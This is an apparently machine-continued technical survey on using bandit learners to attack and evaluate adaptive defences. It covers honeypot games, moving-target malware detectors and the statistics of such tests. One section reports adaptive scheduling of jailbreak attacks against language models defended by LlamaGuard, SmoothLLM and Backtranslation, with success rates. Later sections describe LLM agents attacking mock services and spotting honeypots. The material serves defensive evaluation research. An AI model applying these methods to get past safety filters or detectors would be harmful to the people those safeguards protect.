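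The number of attempts determines how small a gain the test can detect. For a success rate of p and N independent attempts, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N), or about 0.033 when p = 2/3 and N = 200. In a one-sided test at the 5% level with these values, a success rate above roughly 0.72 is unlikely to be luck, and the test has an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.08. Detecting a gain of 0.05 with the same reliability takes about 530 attempts.

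These calculations treat the late rounds as fresh evidence. Reporting the record of whichever channel did best during learning would overstate the attacker's success. Against a uniform guard, luck alone raises the best observed success rate among three channels to about 0.715 on average after 67 tries each. The tester can avoid this bias by fixing the learned strategy and running it on new rounds.

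Fixing the strategy also removes exploration that would otherwise lower the result. With γ at 0.1, EXP3 never succeeds more than about 88% of the time against the uneven guard, even if it has identified the channel that succeeds 90% of the time. The difference was much larger in the bayesianbandits tutorial. Against the opponent who plays rock 70% of the time, UCB chose paper in all of the last 100 rounds, but EXP3-IX chose it in only 70.

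One run of a learner is rarely enough, however many attempts it contains, because early luck affects all the later choices. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) trained attacking language models once under each condition. Two conditions had identical settings for the first two iterations, but their scores for how far the attacks had narrowed already differed by 0.16. The paper acknowledges that differences between its conditions may therefore be due to chance.

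Testers also need to know whether the attacker learned the defence's rule or memorised one sequence of random choices. *Adaptive Traffic Camouflage* (2026) tests a defence that disguises household devices' network traffic against attackers that try to identify the devices. It trains an attacker from scratch for each defence, then reuses it without further training on a new random run of the same defence. The same check works for a bandit attacker, although the paper's attackers aren't bandits. If the attacker's gain disappears in the second run, it had probably learned the particular random sequence. That sequence would still be useful to an attacker if the real defence reused its random seed.

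### A weak spot or a pattern in time

The attacker may gain because the guard neglects a channel or because the guard's schedule is predictable. A neglected channel needs more watching, but a predictable schedule can be fixed by changing its order. To find out which is the cause, the tester can record the guard's positions, shuffle their order and run the learner again. Shuffling removes any pattern in time without changing how often the guard watches each channel.

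The table gives the long-run success rate of a contextual learner that knows its place in any schedule the guard repeats.

| Guard | Original order | Shuffled order | Gain from frequencies | Gain from timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0 | 0 |
| Random with 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.233 | 0 |
| Rotation 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Repeating 1, 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.083 | 0.25 |

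The last guard has both weaknesses. It spends half its time on channel 1, so even an attacker who ignores the order can succeed 75% of the time by attacking another channel. The learner has to start again on the shuffled sequence, because a strategy learned on the original order may do worse than chance on the new one.

The method doesn't work for a defence that reacts to the attacker. A shuffled recording would contain the defence's reactions to attacks that didn't happen in the new run and would lack its reactions to the ones that did.

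### A test on language models

*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (October 2026) used Thompson sampling to choose among 30 fixed attacks, with the aim of making a language model comply with a harmful request within five attempts. The researchers tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma-4-26B and GPT-5.2 without added defences, and GPT-5.2 with each of three defences. Backtranslation infers from the model's answer what the request was really asking for. SmoothLLM varies the prompt slightly and combines the model's responses. LlamaGuard is a separate model that classifies inputs and outputs as safe or unsafe.

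The learner started with a distribution for each attack's success rate, Beta(5p + 1, 5(1 − p) + 1), where p is the rate the researchers had measured on 50 other requests. This gives the old results the weight of five attempts. An attack with a past rate of 80% starts at Beta(5, 2), with a mean of 0.71, and five failures lower the mean to 0.42. For each new request, the learner drew one number from each attack's distribution and tried the attacks from the highest draw to the lowest until one succeeded or it had used its five attempts. It updated the distributions only after finishing the request, so feedback helped only with later requests.

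The table compares this learner with a fixed ranking by past success rate. Each figure is the percentage of requests on which an attack succeeded. The Thompson sampling figures are averages over five orderings of the requests.

| Target | First attempt, fixed ranking | First attempt, Thompson | Within five, fixed ranking | Within five, Thompson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 92.0 | 86.2 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
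| Gemma-4-26B | 59.0 | 49.8 | 90.0 | 87.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 36.0 | 43.2 | 77.0 | 77.6 |
| GPT-5.2 with Backtranslation | 12.0 | 25.4 | 62.0 | 62.2 |
| GPT-5.2 with SmoothLLM | 27.0 | 26.2 | 51.0 | 54.8 |
| GPT-5.2 with LlamaGuard | 3.0 | 5.4 | 19.0 | 25.4 |

Learning reduced first-attempt success where the old ranking was already good, as with DeepSeek and Gemma, probably because the learner tried worse attacks while exploring. Learning helped most when a defence had changed which attacks worked. With LlamaGuard, the attack previously ranked first fell out of the top ten, and the one ranked seventh became the best. But the gains within five attempts were mostly small. They also varied by 2 to 8 percentage points with the order of the requests, so the smaller differences in the table may be noise.

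The researchers also combined the feedback with a language model's judgement of which attacks suited each request. Against LlamaGuard, this attacker succeeded on 34.6% of requests within five attempts. A tester who used only the fixed ranking would have reported 19% for the same defence and the same 30 attacks.

Without the past success rates, Thompson sampling still succeeded on 40% of requests at the first attempt against undefended GPT-5.2, and on 64% within five. Random ordering achieved 5% and 19%. The random baseline seems unreliable, though. On DeepSeek, it succeeded on 15% of requests at the first attempt and 72% within three. If the researchers had drawn a new random order for each request, three attempts averaging 15% success could have reached at most about 45%. They probably used one random order throughout, which would make the baseline depend heavily on which attacks came early.

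### Arms that aren't attacks

An arm can also be a way of preparing an attack. In *AMEBA*, the attacker trains its own imitation of the target classifier and alters inputs to fool the imitation, hoping they will also fool the target. For each query to the target, the attacker chooses between two arms. The first gets the target's classification of another example, to improve the imitation, and the second tests an altered input. The first arm earns a reward if the imitation becomes more accurate, and the second if the target misclassifies the altered input.

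Calzavara and colleagues gave the attacker 1,000 queries and compared Thompson sampling with 15 fixed plans, each of which spent a set number of queries on training and the rest on attacks. Against a spam classifier, Thompson sampling averaged 395 successful evasions, compared with 245 for the best fixed plan. On a wine-quality dataset, it averaged 241, compared with 230. A real attacker wouldn't know in advance which fixed plan was best, so a bandit that only matched that plan would still be useful.

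Much of the gain on the spam data came from another feature of the program, which saved inputs that had failed against the imitation and retried them after the imitation improved. Without this feature, the bandit did worse than the best fixed plan against two of the three spam classifiers. The researchers also acknowledge that the setup violates the assumption of fixed rewards, since every improvement to the imitation changes the success rates of both arms. Thompson sampling worked anyway, perhaps because training the imitation mostly made later attacks more likely to succeed.

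### What a failed attack can establish

If a learner reliably earns more than the minimax value, the defence is exploitable, because the best response earns at least as much as the learner's strategy. The tester only has to check that the successes were real attacks, that the minimax value is correct and that the result is unlikely to be luck.

The opposite inference, from "the learner gained nothing" to "the defence is not exploitable", needs four further premises:

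1. The learner's arms include the best response, or something nearly as good.
2. The learner sees everything that the best response depends on.
3. The test is long enough for the learner to find a good strategy and for the tester to measure the gain.
4. The learner's own attempts don't change the defence in a way that hides better strategies.

The premise about arms is the hardest to check, because nobody can list all possible attacks. *Adaptive Adversaries* notes that the failures a test finds depend on the attacking model and its search procedure. In the three-channel game, an attacker whose only arms are channels 1 and 2 would gain almost nothing against the uneven guard. It would learn to attack channel 2, where it succeeds 70% of the time, and miss channel 3, where attacks succeed 90% of the time. An attacker that lacks context can also miss weaknesses, as the rotation shows.

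The length of the test matters most when the weakness is small. A guard who watches the channels with probabilities 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32 has an exploitability of 0.013. An 80% chance of detecting this weakness would require about 7,700 attempts, even if the attacker already knew which channel to attack. After 200 attempts with a success rate of exactly 2/3, the tester can rule out a gain of more than about 0.055 for the strategy the learner used, but not for strategies it didn't find.

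The fourth premise concerns defences that react, and here low regret can be misleading. Let rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) be the attacker's payoff in round t, which may depend on all of its choices so far. For a given sequence of choices, ordinary regret is

max over a of Σ rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, a) − Σ rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)

Even for the alternative arm a, the formula keeps the defence's reactions to the attacker's actual earlier choices. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed policy regret instead:

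max over a of Σ rₜ(a, …, a) − Σ rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)

This compares what the attacker earned with what it would have earned if it had played arm a from the start and the defence had reacted to that. When the attacker or the defence makes random choices, both definitions use expected payoffs.

Arora and colleagues give an example, easily adapted to a detector, in which ordinary regret and policy regret differ widely. Suppose the detector lets every attacker's first attempt through, then permanently blocks only those who used arm A on that attempt. Over 200 rounds, an attacker who starts with A fails in the last 199, whatever it tries. Its ordinary regret is zero, because no arm would have worked in those rounds. Its policy regret is 199, because playing any other arm from the start would have succeeded every time. No learner can avoid this risk, since it can't know in advance which first arm triggers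 the block. The paper proves that, for every bandit algorithm, there is some reacting opponent against which policy regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

Another of their examples could make the test even more misleading. The opponent calculates EXP3's current probabilities and sets each arm's loss equal to its probability. In the three-channel game, this opponent would be a guard who watches each channel with the same probability that EXP3 attacks it. EXP3's probabilities then become uniform and it succeeds about 2/3 of the time, so the tester sees no gain over the minimax value. But an attacker who stuck to a single channel would succeed almost every time, because the guard would keep expecting it to move elsewhere.

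Learners can do better if the defence reacts only to the last m attempts. Arora and colleagues play the same arm for a batch of rounds longer than m and give the learner only the average result, so most of each batch shows how the defence responds to that arm alone. For EXP3, this reduces policy regret to the order of T^(2/3), but the guarantee is weak in short tests. With three arms and a memory of one round, the main term of the bound is about 2,600 lost successes in 10,000 attempts, and about 195 in 200 attempts.

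The problem may be less serious when the defender also learns gradually. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues prove in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) that if both players use algorithms with low ordinary regret, and changing one observation only slightly alters their later behaviour, both also have low policy regret. EXP3 satisfies this condition. A detector that adjusts its threshold a little after each attack might satisfy it too, but one that bans accounts outright wouldn't.

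Unlike a real attacker, a tester running a simulation can reset the defence. The tester can play each arm alone for a full run from a fresh start and compare the results with the learner's, which measures policy regret directly. This takes one extra run per arm and would expose both the permanent block and the guard that copies EXP3. It would still miss a strategy that depends on switching, such as behaving harmlessly until the detector becomes less strict and then attacking, unless the arms included that whole sequence.

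## Whether bandit learners behave like human attackers

A bandit attacker can reveal a weakness even if it learns very differently from a person. But a defender who uses one to predict what human attackers will achieve needs to know how closely its behavior matches theirs. Gutierrez, Černý and colleagues (2019) compared human and simulated attackers in *Evaluating Models of Human Adversarial Behavior Against Defense Algorithms*. They had 304 people attack a simulated network in an online game, then ran five simulated attackers through the same game.

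### The honeypot game

The network had five nodes. In each of 50 rounds, a computer defender secretly turned some of them into honeypots, which are decoys for catching intruders. The participant then either attacked one node or passed and earned nothing. An attack on a real node earned the node's value minus the points deducted for attacking it, and an attack on a decoy lost those points. The screen showed both possible payoffs for every node, but participants saw only the result of their own attack. Each decoy used 10 to 20 points of the defender's 40-point budget per round, so the defender could turn at most three nodes into decoys.

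Each participant faced one of three defenders:

- The fixed defender (101 people) always put decoys on nodes 2 and 5, which have the highest values.
- The equilibrium defender (100 people) drew a new combination each round. It covered nodes 1, 3 and 4 with probability 0.303, nodes 2 and 3 with 0.095, nodes 2 and 5 with 0.557, and nodes 3 and 5 with 0.045.
- The adaptive defender (103 people) used a bandit algorithm called Learning with Linear Rewards, or LLR.

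The table gives the payoffs, and what each node pays on average against the equilibrium mixture.

| Node | Value | Payoff if real | Payoff if decoy | Chance of a decoy | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | +10 | −5 | 0.303 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 40 | +20 | −20 | 0.652 | −6.1 |
| 3 | 25 | +15 | −10 | 0.443 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 20 | +15 | −5 | 0.303 | 8.9 |
| 5 | 35 | +20 | −15 | 0.602 | −1.1 |

The best plan against the mixture is to attack node 4 every time, which earns an average of 50 × (0.697 × 15 − 0.303 × 5), or about 447 points. This matches the optimum Gutierrez and colleagues state. Against the fixed decoys, an attacker who always chooses node 3 or 4 earns 750.

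LLR spends the first five rounds covering every node at least once. After that, it gives each node the score

θ̂ᵢ + √(4 ln n / mᵢ)

where θ̂ᵢ is the average reward from decoys on node i, mᵢ is the number of rounds in which LLR has covered that node, and n is the round number. A decoy earns the node's value if it catches the attacker and nothing otherwise. LLR then covers the affordable combination with the highest total score. It is close to UCB1, except that it plays several arms at once.

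### What people achieved

| Defender | Mean score | Median | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed decoys | 611.93 | 675 | −375 | 750 |
| Equilibrium mixture | 247.81 | 290 | −185 | 570 |
| LLR | 172.6 | 160 | −85 | 640 |

People quickly learned to avoid the fixed decoys. They did worst against LLR. The 75-point gap between LLR and the mixture is nearly four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be luck. But LLR's advantage took at least 20 rounds to appear, so a shorter experiment could have missed it. Gutierrez and colleagues conclude that decoy systems must adapt to stop attackers from learning them easily.

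The mixture was a rather weak opponent, though. For each of nodes 2 to 5, the node's value times its chance of being real is about 13.9, so the mixture would be the best possible defence if attacks were free. But attacks have a cost, and node 4 costs little to attack, so a rational attacker would always choose it. The defender would then do better by always putting a decoy there, so the mixture isn't an equilibrium of the game that people played.

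The minimax value of this game is about 2.94 points per round, or 147 over 50 rounds. A defender can hold attackers to that average by randomly covering nodes 1, 3 and 4 in 48% of rounds, nodes 2 and 5 in 40%, nodes 4 and 5 in 9%, and nodes 2 and 4 in 3%. Because 147 is less than the 172.6 points people earned against LLR, the experiment doesn't show that adaptive defences beat random ones, only that LLR beat one particular mixture.

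### Predictable but hard to learn

LLR makes no random choices after its first five rounds, so an attacker who knew the algorithm and its opening moves could predict every later decoy. The budget always leaves at least one real node that yields at least 15 points, so this attacker would earn at least 675 points in the last 45 rounds.

Participants earned about a quarter of that in the whole game. They didn't know the algorithm and saw only one payoff per round. *Evaluating Models of Human Behavior in an Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, another version of the study, argues that this limited feedback means an attacker can never fully exploit LLR. That may be true of someone who has to learn by playing, but not of someone who already knows the algorithm. LLR is predictable in principle and highly exploitable, but most people couldn't learn it in 50 rounds.

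The human attackers may have learned very little. An attacker who picks nodes 2 to 5 at random, with probabilities of 0.17, 0.28, 0.35 and 0.20, earns an average of at least 147 points against any defender without learning anything. People scored only 26 points more than that.

Gutierrez and colleagues also recorded how often people switched to a different node after hitting a decoy and after a success. People kept switching after successes throughout the game against LLR, but did so less over time against the other two defenders. Switching makes sense against LLR because each catch raises a node's score and makes another decoy on it more likely. After hitting a decoy, however, people switched about as often against the mixture as against LLR, even though the mixture doesn't react to catches and the best plan against it is to stay on node 4. They may have moved after a loss out of habit.

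### How the simulated attackers worked

Each simulated attacker played 100 games against each defender. Four used simple rules or standard bandit algorithms:

- Win-stay-lose-shift attacks the same node again after a success and picks another at random after a failure.
- Epsilon-greedy attacks a random node 20% of the time and otherwise the one with the best average so far.
- Decreasing epsilon-greedy starts with entirely random attacks and reduces their share to zero by the end.
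- Thompson sampling draws a success rate for each node as usual, but multiplies it by the node's value and subtracts the attack cost before comparing nodes.

The fifth attacker was a model of human memory based on instance-based learning. According to this theory, people judge an option by recalling similar past decisions and their outcomes, and recent or frequent experiences come to mind more easily. Leaving aside random noise and an adjustment for similar nodes, the model gives each outcome of attacking a node the weight

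Σ (t − t′)^(−d)

where t is the current round, the sum runs over the past rounds t′ with that outcome, and d sets how fast memories fade. The model averages the node's two payoffs using these weights, then attacks the node with the highest result.

Suppose an attacker succeeded on node 4 ten and eight rounds ago, and hit a decoy there in the last round. With d = 0.1, the successes have a combined weight of 1.61 and the failure has a weight of 1, so the model's estimated value for another attack is 7.3 points. With d = 1.2, the combined weight of the successes is only 0.15, and the estimate falls to −2.5.

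### How closely they matched people

The table shows the scores against LLR and how far each attacker's behaviour was from people's, with zero meaning a perfect match. The distance is an average over four measures: overall switching, switching after a decoy, switching after a success, and choosing the best node. For each measure, Gutierrez and colleagues took the root-mean-square difference between the proportions of people and of simulated attackers across the 50 rounds.

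| Attacker | Mean score against LLR | Highest score against LLR | Distance, LLR | Distance, fixed decoys | Distance, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 172.6 | 640 | – | – | – |
| Instance-based learning | 198.9 | 685 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Decreasing epsilon-greedy | 265.1 | 480 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 292.4 | 590 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Epsilon-greedy | 303.9 | 640 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
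| Thompson sampling | 332 | 585 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

Instance-based learning matched people most closely on three of the four measures against both the fixed decoys and LLR. Its lead over Thompson sampling against LLR was tiny, however. Thompson sampling matched people most closely on three of the four measures against the mixture. Gutierrez and colleagues suggest that the mixture's fixed success rates explain this.

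Against LLR, Thompson sampling matched people's behaviour about as well as the memory model did, but earned nearly twice as many points as people. The switching measures record how often an attacker switches nodes, but not which nodes it chooses. Slightly better choices also add up, because hitting a real node instead of a decoy earns the node's full value. On a node worth 25 points, avoiding a decoy in an extra 13% of rounds would earn about 160 more points over the game, roughly the gap between Thompson sampling and people.

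The memory model had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers fitted its settings to the human data, separately for each defender, using the same four measures. Thompson sampling had no settings to fit. The fitting didn't use the scores, so the memory model's score of 198.9 is better evidence that it resembles people. But its scores varied much more than people's, with a standard deviation of 193 compared with 123.

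The fitted values of d were 0.1 for LLR, 0.5 for the mixture and 1.2 for the fixed decoys. By the model's formula, a low d means that old results count almost as much as new ones, so the model relied less on recent experience against LLR than against the fixed decoys. In the other version of the study, the researchers interpret the values the opposite way. A long memory would be a disadvantage against a defender that keeps moving its decoys, and might help explain the low scores. But the researchers fitted d together with the amount of noise, so its value alone is weak evidence about how people remember.

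### Stress tests and forecasts

A defender who used Thompson sampling to forecast losses to human attackers would have predicted 332 points against LLR, almost double the actual average. The result is still useful as a stress test, because 332 is far above the minimax value of 147. It shows that an attacker can learn to exploit LLR within 50 rounds, even though most people didn't.

Even in this game, the bandit attacker was a cautious stand-in only for the average person. The best participant scored 640 against LLR, more than Thompson sampling did in any of its 100 games. A defender who faces many attackers may care more about the best of them than about the average. Gutierrez and colleagues report the simulated attackers' scores only against LLR, so it is unclear whether their scores would rank the three defenders in the same order as people's scores did.

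People outperform bandit algorithms in some other tasks. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used data from 31 people who chose among four options for 300 rounds while the average rewards drifted. People had lower regret than the standard bandit algorithms and the language models in the comparison. The players' choices did not affect how these rewards drifted, whereas LLR reacts to the attacker. People may be better at following gradual changes than at working out how an opponent responds to them. If so, a bandit attacker could understate the threat that humans pose to a defence that changes gradually.

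### Novices, small stakes and one network

The participants were workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and didn't need to know anything about security. They earned $1 plus a bonus of up to $3.25 for about ten minutes of work. The person who scored −375 against the fixed decoys probably rushed through the game.

Gutierrez and colleagues reply that the game makes everyone an expert, because every attack on a real node succeeds. Participants only had to choose targets, and the researchers argue that experts do this with the same basic cognition as anyone else. But an expert might recognise decoys by their appearance or know where defenders usually place them. The game allows neither, so it tests only how people learn from outcomes. Participants who were caught lost 5 to 20 points and could continue, while a real intruder might lose access altogether. Everyone attacked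 the same five nodes, so the gap between people and algorithms could easily be larger or smaller on another network.

Later studies support the memory model more than they support the specific scores. In *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Cyber Deception*, Cranford, Tambe and colleagues (2021) found that an instance-based learning model accurately reproduced people's choices in a game about insider attacks. The game's defence, which was designed for perfectly rational attackers, did worse against people than the theory predicted. *Modeling the effects of different honeypot proportions in a deception-based security game* reports that such a model could account for people's choices even with standard settings from ACT-R, a general theory of cognition. Standard settings matter because a defender testing a new defence has no human data for tuning the model.

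A humanlike attacker isn't necessarily an easy opponent. In the simulations in *A Cyber-War Between Bots* (Du, Prebot and colleagues, 2023), attackers based on instance-based learning were harder to defend against than deterministic ones. The honeypot study and the papers by Cranford and Du aren't fully independent confirmations, because Gonzalez, who helped develop instance-based learning theory, co-wrote all of them.

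### Language models as attackers

Real attackers may also be automated, and human scores are a poor guide to how well those attackers would do. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) compared language models with 411 people in 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 computer opponents. Some opponents followed fixed patterns, and others tracked the player's habits and countered the predicted next move. The leading models won more often than people and could beat more complex opponents. This suggests they might also learn a defender like LLR faster, although rock-paper-scissors has no attack costs or decoys.

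Language models can still follow patterns of their own. In another rock-paper-scissors study, *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025), the next move depended significantly on the previous outcome for 36 of 90 people and in 63 of 126 model runs.

A language model that encounters real decoys can also read what it finds, so it doesn't have to learn from outcomes alone. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) set small models to steal records from a mock web service. In two exploratory sessions, a model with 9.7 billion parameters ignored every decoy, because a leaked password-like key already gave it what it needed. Ghifiardi then replaced the leaked key with a fake one that cut off anyone who used it. A model with 4 billion parameters used the fake key in 19 of 20 sessions. It stole nothing in any of them, but it also stole nothing in 20 other sessions where Ghifiardi had removed the leaked key without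 replacing it. The fake key helped to identify the attacker but had no measurable effect on theft beyond that of removing the leak. In a separate trial, a legitimate language-model agent also used the fake key and lost its access.

A bandit model whose arms are network nodes would not capture most of this, because it doesn't represent what a decoy looks like or whether the attacker has a reason to touch it. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper based on a study by Prinos, Brush and Denton at the security company Horizon3.ai, compared 10,962 decisions by 21 AI models with those of 47 human security testers. It concludes that deception still works on AI attackers, but for different reasons than on people.

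Automated attackers also differ from one another. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites a test of Rouxii, a language-model system for security testing. Rouxii correctly identified open-source honeypots in 19% of cases with an ordinary prompt and in 97% when the prompt listed clues to look for. A defender who tested honeypots only against Rouxii with the ordinary prompt would have badly underestimated how often it could identify them with the list of clues.

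## Detectors that randomise or change over time

An evasion that works once against a fixed detector keeps working until the defender repairs the detector. Moving-target defences try to prevent this by changing the detector while it runs. The defender can draw a model at random from a pool for each input, replace the models on a schedule, let a bandit algorithm choose the model, or respond differently when a series of queries looks suspicious. A persistent attacker can still learn something in each case.

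### Drawing a model at random

Suppose that a pool has K models and the detector uses model j with probability qⱼ, drawing again for every input. Let mⱼ(x) be 1 if model j misses attack x and 0 if it catches it. The attack then gets through with probability

q₁m₁(x) + q₂m₂(x) + … + q_K m_K(x)

and the attacker's best response is the attack with the largest sum. Take three models and three attacks, each of which gets past a different model. A defender who always used one model would let one of the attacks through every time. A defender who uses each model a third of the time lets every attack through a third of the time, which is the minimax value of this small game.

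The attacker never finds out which model gave a verdict, but can still learn which attacks work best because each has a fixed success rate. This is the stochastic bandit setting, which suits UCB1 and Thompson sampling. The randomness slows the attacker down, because a single try no longer shows whether an attack works, as it would against a fixed detector. Telling a success rate of 30% from one of 20% takes about 230 tries of each attack, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a one-sided test at the 5% level.

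### Four moving-target malware detectors

Rashid and Such (2023), in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, tested four such defences. StratDef and MTDeep can use a different model for each query. Morphence generates new models after a set number of queries, and DeepMTD does so when the system is idle. Rashid and Such also designed StratDef, so they weren't neutral judges of it.

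Each defence was given the same inputs 100 times to measure how much its verdicts varied. StratDef's verdicts varied by an average of 5.7% on DREBIN, a collection of Android apps, and 2.7% on SLEIPNIR, a collection of Windows programs. MTDeep and DeepMTD gave nearly constant verdicts, and Morphence's verdicts changed only after it had used up its query budget.

StratDef may have switched models often despite its low figures, because a switch changes the verdict only if the models disagree, and good models agree on most ordinary files. Variation on ordinary files is also a poor guide to variation on evasions. Rashid and Such resubmitted successful evasions 100 times each. Those that the attacker had prepared on its own copies of the detector got past StratDef again 53% of the time on SLEIPNIR but 95% on DREBIN, where verdicts on ordinary files had varied more. Most of the models StratDef used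 for DREBIN probably had the same weak points. Against the other three defences, evasions worked again every time.

MTDeep barely varied the model it used because its optimiser kept choosing a single model. It calculates the probability of using each model from a Stackelberg game between the defender and the attackers, and the best mixture can be a pure strategy, which uses one model all the time. Suppose model A catches 90% of one kind of attack and 60% of another, while model B catches 80% and 50%. Any use of B lowers detection of both kinds, so always using A is optimal against the attacks in the game. But an attacker searching for new evasions then faces a detector that doesn't change.

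### How often attackers got through

Rashid and Such simulated two main types of attack. In the first, the attacker trains its own copies of the detector and alters malware until it fools enough of the copies, hoping that it will also fool the original. In the second, the attacker changes a file's recorded features step by step and queries the detector after each change. The table gives average evasion rates, with the highest in brackets. AndroZoo is a second collection of Android apps.

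| Collection | Trained copies | Repeated queries | Repeated queries, training data known |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 56% (96.3%) | 72% (99%) | 84.6% (99%) |
| SLEIPNIR | 12.9% (42.3%) | 69% (91%) | 91% (94%) |
| AndroZoo | 50.3% (96.1%) | 90.3% (100%) | 79.6% (100%) |

The columns aren't strictly comparable, because the first covers only files that had already fooled the copies, and the query averages include ordinary detectors that Rashid and Such tested for comparison. The rates for trained copies on SLEIPNIR are low partly because the attacker could add features there but not remove them. Attackers needed fewer than 100 queries on average to get past most of the defences on the Android collections, and fewer than 150 on SLEIPNIR.

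StratDef did better than most. Attackers who trained copies of it evaded it less than 1% of the time on AndroZoo, and attackers who only made queries succeeded on about 20% of DREBIN files. Several of the moving-target defences did no better than a single neural network trained on evasions.

These attackers were fairly simple. One that queried the detector without knowing its training data chose its changes at random and used the verdicts only to decide when to stop. Unlike a bandit attacker, it carried nothing over from one file to the next, so an attacker that learns might need fewer queries. However, the experiment altered lists of features rather than working programs, so some of the evasions might be hard to build.

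### Replacing models on a schedule

Each replacement of the detector is a breakpoint for a bandit attacker, but the detector stays fixed between replacements. Evasions that exploit a weakness shared by the old and new models also keep working after the change.

The attacker may be able to find out the schedule too. Rashid and Such submitted one input to Morphence thousands of times and noted when the verdict changed. They inferred that the models changed after at most about 1,000 queries. On a quiet system, an attacker who needs 100 queries to find an evasion could easily finish before the models change. On a busy one, other users' queries would trigger the change sooner. Rashid and Such recommend changing models at times that don't depend on users' activity, and assuming that attackers will learn the settings.

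### Letting a bandit choose the detector

In *Apollon*, Paya, Arroni and colleagues (2024) gave the bandit algorithm to the defender. Apollon looks for intrusions in network traffic with five standard classifiers. Each classifier is an arm of the bandit and earns a reward when its verdict is correct. Thompson sampling chooses the classifier for each request, and Apollon combines the verdicts of classifiers that tie. It also sorts the traffic into two groups and trains separate versions of the classifiers for each group, to make its behaviour harder to copy.

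The researchers attacked Apollon and each classifier separately with three published methods. ZOO estimates how the detector's scores respond to small changes in its input, HopSkipJump uses only the verdicts, and the third method trains a neural network to generate evasive traffic. The table gives the share of attacks detected.

| Attack | Random forest alone | Best single classifier | Apollon |
|---|---|---|---|
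| ZOO | 54.6% | 57.8% | 87.7% |
| HopSkipJump | 0% | 18% | 52.6% |
| Generated traffic | 0% | 0% | 42.5% |

All three methods learn from the detector's responses, so this was a test against learning attackers. But each attack ran for only 100 iterations or rounds of training, and Paya and colleagues expect that longer attacks would do better. The methods also weren't designed for random detectors. One unlucky draw can mislead an attacker that treats every answer as final, but repeating queries would let it average out the randomness. Paya and colleagues also report about 50% accuracy for classifiers that detected no attacks, although this figure should be 0% if the test data consist only of attacks, as they say.

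Apollon's bandit made nearly the same choices with and without an attack, using either a random forest or a random forest combined with a decision tree for about two thirds of requests. The researchers attribute this to starting every experiment from the same distributions. Any protection therefore came mostly from uncertainty about which model would handle a request, not from learning about the attacker. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, so these two options may well share weaknesses.

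Apollon made many more mistakes on ordinary traffic than the random forest alone. On the dataset used for the attacks, Apollon was 97.4% accurate and the random forest 99.96%, so Apollon made 65 times as many errors. On another dataset, Apollon was 90.6% accurate and the random forest 99.93%. Paya and colleagues call Apollon's performance comparable to that of the other classifiers, but a security team would probably notice the difference.

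Thompson sampling is a strange choice for a defender who wants to be unpredictable, because it becomes less random as it learns. Suppose one classifier is right 99% of the time and another 97%. Thompson sampling would choose the worse one about 19% of the time after 100 labelled requests each, and less than 0.1% of the time after 1,000 each. The rewards can also be wrong, because a missed attack looks like harmless traffic. The defender may record it as a correct verdict and trust the classifier more.

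### When switching is expensive

Loading a new model or changing a system can interrupt service. *Learning Effective Strategies for Moving Target Defense with Switching Costs* (Viswanathan, Bose and Paruchuri, 2023) studies this problem for a defender who switches between versions of a web application that use different programming languages and databases. The paper doesn't test detectors, but a defender with a pool of detectors could use the same method.

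Their method is a version of follow-the-perturbed-leader, which adds random noise to estimated rewards and picks the option that then looks best. In each round, the defender usually chooses the configuration c with the highest value of

r̂_c − z_c − s(current, c)

where r̂_c is the estimated reward, z_c is a fresh random number from an exponential distribution, and s is the cost of switching to c. In 0.7% of rounds, it picks a configuration at random. The method assumes nothing about the attacker's aims or skills, and lets the attacker see all past configurations. The defender only has to observe its own losses.

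Viswanathan and colleagues tested the method for 1,000 rounds against several simulated attackers, including one that learns by a similar algorithm and one that plays the best response to the defender's past frequencies. Against the best-response attacker, in their larger simulations, the method's gain over uniformly random switching was 72% greater than that of a version of EXP3 designed for switching costs. In a smaller simulation, no defence was clearly best. One defence with full information about the rewards performed poorly because it changed configuration about 500 times, incurring high switching costs.

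An attacker who only counts frequencies may miss a pattern that the switching cost creates. Suppose two configurations have equal estimated rewards, a switch costs 0.2, and the random numbers average 0.1, which is the researchers' setting. The defender then switches with probability ½ × e^(−0.2/0.1), or about 7%. Each configuration is in use half of the time in the long run, so an attacker who relies on frequencies guesses correctly 50% of the time, while one who expects no change is right about 93% of the time. The shuffled-order control would reveal this weakness.

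In *A Factored MDP Approach to Moving Target Defense with Dynamic Threat Modeling*, Bose, Paruchuri and Kumar (2024) proved that Arora and colleagues' negative result on policy regret also holds for any way of switching between two or more configurations, so no method is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best fixed configuration against every attacker.

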